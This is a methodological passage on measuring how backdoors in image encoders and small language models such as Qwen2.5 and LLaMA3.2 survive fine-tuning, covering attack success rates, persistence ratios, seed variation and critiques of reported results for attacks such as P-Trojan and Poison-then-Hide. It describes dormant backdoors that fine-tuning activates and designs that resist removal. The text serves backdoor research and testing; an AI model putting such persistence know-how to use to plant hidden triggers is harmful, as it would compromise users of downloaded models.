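PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square change in pixel brightness. A higher score means a smaller change. Another score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images.

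If a trigger pattern changes no pixel by more than 8 levels, its PSNR is at least 30.1 decibels, and halving that limit to 4 levels raises the minimum to 36.1. A white 10 × 10 square on a plain mid-grey image of 32 × 32 pixels has a PSNR of about 16. Plotting success against PSNR shows how conspicuous a trigger must be before it works. PSNR doesn't measure whether the backdoor reached the downstream classifier, because it is calculated only from the clean and triggered images and is the same whether the encoder is backdoored or clean.

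## How much of the backdoor survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, leave it intact or activate it. To measure which of these happened, a tester needs two scores for the same backdoor. Let A₀ be the ASR before adaptation and A₁ the ASR afterwards. A₁ alone is the rate at which the trigger works on the user's classifier. The survival difference is A₁ − A₀. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, use a ratio instead, which they call Persis:

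Persis = A₁ / A₀

Suppose the user in the truck example first trains only the head on frozen features, and 90% of the triggered animals are classified as "truck". Full fine-tuning then lowers the ASR to 70%. The survival difference is −20 points and Persis is 77.8%.

Neither formula includes a clean control. In the truck example, the control labels 10% of the triggered animals "truck", so if fine-tuning had erased the backdoor completely, the ASR would be about 10% and Persis would still be 11%. A tester can subtract the control's rates, c₀ before and c₁ after:

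corrected ratio = (A₁ − c₁) / (A₀ − c₀)

If the control's rate is 10% both times, this gives 60/80, or 75%, for the backdoor that survived and 0% for the one that didn't.

### Where the ratio misleads

Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in small language models that classify film reviews from SST-2. When the trigger was present, the model was supposed to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that". They then fine-tuned each model in two rounds, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean reviews.

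P-Trojan is the paper's own attack. BadNet uses a fixed trigger of rare tokens, BadNet-CE optimises the trigger on the poisoned examples, and BadEdit changes the model's weights directly.

| Model | Attack | ASR at release (%) | ASR after round 1 (%) | ASR after round 2 (%) | Persis after round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
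| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 | 98.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit and P-Trojan both have a Persis of 100%, although BadEdit's trigger works on about half the prompts and P-Trojan's works on all of them. The ratio alone doesn't show this difference, but Cui and colleagues do note that BadEdit's low ASR limits its practical effect.

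BadEdit's true ratio on that model is 55/49, or 112%, so Cui and colleagues apparently capped the measure at 100%, which hides any increase. The increase here may be noise, though. Every ASR in the study is a whole percentage, as it would be if the test used 100 prompts. The standard error near 50% would then be about five percentage points, and scores of 49%, 53% and 55% would be consistent with no change.

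The ratio also tends to favour weak attacks. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight image backdoors on a common platform and found that attacks with a lower ASR tend to transfer better. This may be a real property of the attacks, but a ratio could produce the same pattern even if fine-tuning had erased the backdoors. In a task with ten equal classes, an erased backdoor still has an ASR of about 10% if the tester includes images that already belong to the target class. Its Persis is then 10% if its ASR started at 100%, but 25% if it started at 40%. Weak attacks also don't always last. Of the two weakest attacks at release on Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit kept nearly all of its effect and BadNet lost all of it.

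### Dormant backdoors

If a backdoor has an ASR of 2% at release and 97% after fine-tuning, its Persis is 48.5, or 4,850%. If A₀, the ASR at release, were 1% instead, Persis would double to 97, though the user's classifier would be equally vulnerable. The survival difference would rise only from 95 to 96 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of Poison-then-Hide and earlier attacks before and after full fine-tuning. These are some of their results, averaged over five seeds.

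| Task and encoder | Attack | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC, ResNet50 | Poison-then-Hide | 0.01 | 87.05 | +87.04 |
| RESISC, CLIP | Poison-then-Hide | 6.11 | 60.41 | +54.30 |
| RESISC, CLIP | FAB | 99.96 | 2.01 | −97.95 |
| RESISC, CLIP | Latent | 0.74 | 1.88 | +1.14 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | Poison-then-Hide | 7.24 | 54.10 | +46.86 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | Hibernated | 11.65 | 53.81 | +42.16 |
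| SVHN, ResNet18 | FAB | 99.94 | 52.33 | −47.61 |

Poison-then-Hide's ASR rose in all five tested combinations of task and encoder, by about 57 points on average. Its Persis with ResNet50 on RESISC would be around 8,700, but this is meaningless because it depends on an ASR of 0.01%, which is less than one image in a test set of 6,400.

The three attacks on SVHN show why A₁ should come first in any report. Their A₁ values are within two points of each other, so a user would be about equally exposed to all three. Their survival differences, however, range from −48 to +47, mostly because some attacks were better hidden at release than others.

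FAB lost 97.9 points with CLIP, but there may have been little backdoor for fine-tuning to remove. Before fine-tuning, the classifier was right on only 2.11% of ordinary RESISC images. A classifier that labelled every image "parking lot", with or without the trigger, would have about that accuracy and an ASR of 100%. The Camelyon17 results follow the same pattern. About half of those images belong to the target class, and FAB on CLIP had an accuracy of 50.50% and an ASR of 100% before fine-tuning. The flip rate before fine-tuning would show whether the trigger had much effect, but the comparison includes only the conventional ASR.

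The Latent attack was hidden before fine-tuning and stayed ineffective afterwards. Jin and colleagues give its success rate as 2% both before and after, although the first figure is 0.74%. The second is close to the share of parking lots in the test set, so the small rise isn't a sign that fine-tuning activated the backdoor.

BADBONE, the attack by Yang and colleagues, is designed to work only when the user's learned prompt and the trigger are both present. Without a prompt, the backdoored model assigned 0.10% of triggered ImageNet images to the target label, the same as a clean model and as chance with 1,000 classes. Once the user had learned a prompt for CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with ResNet50 was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for the clean control. Learning the prompt didn't change the model's weights, so this backdoor didn't have to survive fine-tuning in the usual sense. It was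 already complete in the released model, but the first test didn't activate it because the prompt was missing.

However, the test without a prompt needs to be repeated. For each of three models, Yang and colleagues report exactly the same misclassification rate on triggered images for the clean and backdoored versions. The rate for ResNet50 is 24.16%, even though its backdoored version misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images. The rows for the backdoored models may repeat the clean models' results, in which case the 0.10% figure is also unconfirmed.

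Testing the released model doesn't measure how much of a backdoor reaches the user. A more useful baseline is a head trained on the encoder's frozen features for the user's own task. The labels are then the same before and after fine-tuning, so any difference in the backdoor's effect comes from changes in the encoder and head. Testing this baseline can still miss a backdoor that only full fine-tuning activates.

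A low ASR after adaptation may not last. Jin and colleagues took classifiers already fine-tuned on RESISC and removed the neurons that respond least to ordinary images, which cut the ASR from 87.05% to 20.13%. More fine-tuning on clean data then raised it to 47.63%. BadNet-CE's ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B also rose, from 4% after the first round of training to 17% after the second. A tester should therefore measure ASR again after each later round.

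### Layers, learning rate and steps

The choice of which layers to tune can alone determine whether the backdoor survives. Yao and colleagues planted a Latent backdoor at the 14th of the 16 layers of a face-recognition model. The attack success rate was 100% when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers and 0% when the user tuned any layer before the 14th. Jin and colleagues describe this as a drop from 99% to 0%. It is the same outcome as the 1.88% they measured on RESISC, since Yao and colleagues tested only with faces of people other than the target.

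Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the user tuned more layers on the same small dataset, which makes users less likely to tune many layers. Updating few weights doesn't necessarily protect the user. In the LoRA run mentioned earlier, Poison-then-Hide had an ASR of 54.98% on SVHN, about the same as with full fine-tuning.

Cui and colleagues repeated their second round of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways, always starting with a P-Trojan backdoor.

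| Fine-tuning in round 2 | ASR (%) | Accuracy on film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no film reviews | 67 | 80.83 |
| All weights, with film reviews | 100 | 87.79 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 94.95 |

P-Trojan's main reported result, over 99% persistence, comes from runs with film reviews mixed into the training data. Without the reviews, a third of the effect disappears. The proposed explanation is that P-Trojan's trigger makes learning the backdoor and learning the clean task change the model in similar ways. Training that preserves the model's ability to classify reviews therefore also preserves the backdoor.

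Other clean data can have the opposite effect. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labeled copies of the images that the attacker had used to plant the backdoor. The ASR was 99.65% with none of these images, 7.22% with three quarters of them, and zero with all of them. Researchers should therefore report whether the attacker's and user's data overlap.

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. Jin and colleagues derive a limit on the total movement. Let θ₀ be the weights at release, θ_T the weights after T steps, η the learning rate, γ the length of the gradient at the start, and L a bound on how quickly the gradient can change. Then

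‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ (γ / L) × ((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

When ηLT is small, the right-hand side is about γηT. Doubling either the learning rate η or the number of steps T then roughly doubles the movement the bound allows, so a tester who reports only one of them hasn't specified how much fine-tuning was done. The formula assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, and it gives only the maximum movement. Jin and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't explain why fine-tuning reactivates a backdoor.

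Many papers report training length in epochs (full passes through the data) instead of steps. In the earlier test where Poison-then-Hide worked on SVHN but not on MNIST, the user trained for two epochs on each dataset with batches of 128 images. That is about 9,400 steps for the roughly 600,000 SVHN images and 940 for the 60,000 MNIST images. The backdoor failed on MNIST after a tenth as many steps, so longer training can't explain the failure.

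### Distance between datasets

A backdoor might fade as the user's data become less like the attacker's. Jin and colleagues measured the difference between RESISC and UC Merced with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two sets of image features. The FID was 0.0148 between two parts of RESISC and 0.1590 between RESISC and UC Merced, more than ten times as large.

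Poison-then-Hide's attack success rate (ASR) did not fall when the user fine-tuned on UC Merced instead of RESISC. With ResNet50 it was 87.05% on RESISC and 94.11% on UC Merced, and with CLIP it was 60.41% and 61.04%. UC Merced has fewer classes, which raises the conventional ASR, but only by about one percentage point at these rates. Both datasets have a similar parking-lot class, which may matter more than the overall distance between them.

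The MNIST test does show a sharp loss, which an extra measurement helps explain. Jin and colleagues took the classifiers they had fine-tuned on SVHN and tested them on MNIST without further training.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37 | 45.22 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18 | 1.07 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39 | 0.04 |

The first two rows describe the same classifiers, so the backdoor was still in the weights when the trigger stopped working. The trigger pattern apparently has little effect on handwritten digits. A tester with only the first and last rows would probably have concluded that fine-tuning on MNIST erased the backdoor. Testing the same classifier on both datasets shows whether the trigger failed because the model changed or because the images did.

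A high ASR can also mislead when the data used to prepare the backdoor differ greatly from the downstream data. Yang and colleagues prepared one backdoor with photographs of faces, labelled by gender, and had the user learn a prompt for CIFAR-10. The ASR was 79.26%, but this is not good evidence of transfer because accuracy on ordinary images was 11.50%, so the classifier may have assigned most images to the target class even without the trigger. When they prepared the backdoor with STL-10, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.64% and accuracy was 54.16%, the same as the control's, which is good evidence of transfer.

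### Why the fine-tuning run is the unit of repetition

Fine-tuning the same encoder twice can produce two different classifiers. Testing one classifier on more images gives a more precise ASR for that classifier, but no information about the next one. The tester has to repeat the fine-tuning to estimate how well a backdoor survives in general.

For S runs whose ASRs have a standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval is

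average ASR ± t × s / √S

where t is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. The five invented seeds used earlier to illustrate proxy labels had ASRs of 75%, 74%, 78%, 72% and 31%. Their average is 66% and s is 19.7, so the interval is ±24 points. If the tester instead pooled the 200 scored images from each run and treated them as 1,000 independent trials, the interval would be ±3 points. That would be far too narrow, and not one of the five runs falls inside it.

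Published attack success rates can vary widely across seeds. Poison-then-Hide's rate with CLIP on RESISC is 60.41%, with an interval of ±15.05 points across seeds. Sampling of test images accounts for an interval of only about ±1.2 points, because there are 6,400 of them.

Even that is probably too small. Jin and colleagues report the ResNet50 result on RESISC as 87.05% ± 1.67 in one table and 87.05% ± 2.37 in another. The second interval is 1.42 times as wide as the first, which is the ratio of 2.78, the multiplier for five seeds, to 1.96, the multiplier for large samples. The first table therefore seems to use the large-sample multiplier, and its intervals should be about 42% wider.

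With only five runs, an experiment can also miss the cases where ASR is low. On UC Merced with ResNet50, Poison-then-Hide had an ASR of 94.11% ± 1.20 over five seeds, but 85.84% ± 13.98 over ten runs in a later comparison. If the ten include the original five, the other five averaged 77.6%.

In the overlap experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) with a quarter of the attacker's images was 46.66% ± 48.89. That interval runs from −2.23%, which is impossible for a share of images, to 95.55%. When results vary this much, the individual values are more useful than an average.

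In the MNIST test, each seed had its own backdoored encoder, so the intervals combine variation from planting the backdoor with variation from fine-tuning. This works for comparing attacks, but a tester who wants to know the risk of one downloaded encoder should keep that encoder and repeat only the fine-tuning. A tester who fine-tunes several encoders several times each can estimate the two kinds of variation separately.

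### Paired comparisons

If two attacks share the same conditions in each run, a tester can compare them run by run, which removes variation that affects both. Jin and colleagues used an exact sign-flip test to do this for the lead over Hibernated mentioned earlier and for three other leads. If neither attack is better, each difference in ASR is equally likely to be positive or negative, so ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the one observed.

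| Encoder and task | Closest earlier attack | Lead of Poison-then-Hide (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Camelyon17 | Hibernated | 3.56 ± 2.62 | 0.0176 |
| ResNet50, UC Merced | FAB | 66.43 ± 12.71 | 0.0039 |
| CLIP, Camelyon17 | FAB | 6.80 ± 6.11 | 0.0625 |
| CLIP, UC Merced | NeuBA | 46.36 ± 15.47 | 0.0078 |

The 3.56-point lead is better supported than the 6.80-point lead because it varied less from pair to pair. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the larger lead is significant.

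The reported p-value for ResNet50 on UC Merced, 0.0039, doesn't match a test on ten pairs. The average lead is 66.43 points, and the interval is so narrow that all ten differences must have been positive. Only one of the 1,024 sign combinations would then reach the observed average, giving a p-value of about 0.001. The reported value is 1/256, which is what eight pairs would give, but the conclusion is the same either way.

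### Averages over targets and tasks

An average over target classes can hide a class that is much easier to attack than the others. Jin and colleagues describe their main SVHN results as averages over all ten digits. But the same 54.10% average appears in their MNIST comparison, where the only target was the digit 2, and the two intervals again differ by a factor of 1.42. The main result may therefore come from a single digit, so readers can't tell whether other digits are easier to attack.

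Planting many targets in one model can also make the backdoors less effective. Yao and colleagues put backdoors for several politicians into one face-recognition model. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

Averages over tasks depend heavily on which tasks the tester chose. Poison-then-Hide's average rise in ASR is 57 points, but individual rises range from 40 to 87. The smallest was on Camelyon17 with ResNet50, where the ASR went from 57.63% to 97.78%. With two equal classes, a hidden backdoor that starts at chance can rise by at most 50 points, while on RESISC it can rise by nearly 98. Adding two-class tasks would therefore lower the average even if the attack worked perfectly on all of them.

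The worst case for a user is the target and task with the highest A₁, and a report should list it next to the average. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates its ASR, as with proxy labels, so the tester should choose the worst case on one set of fine-tuning runs and measure its ASR on new runs.
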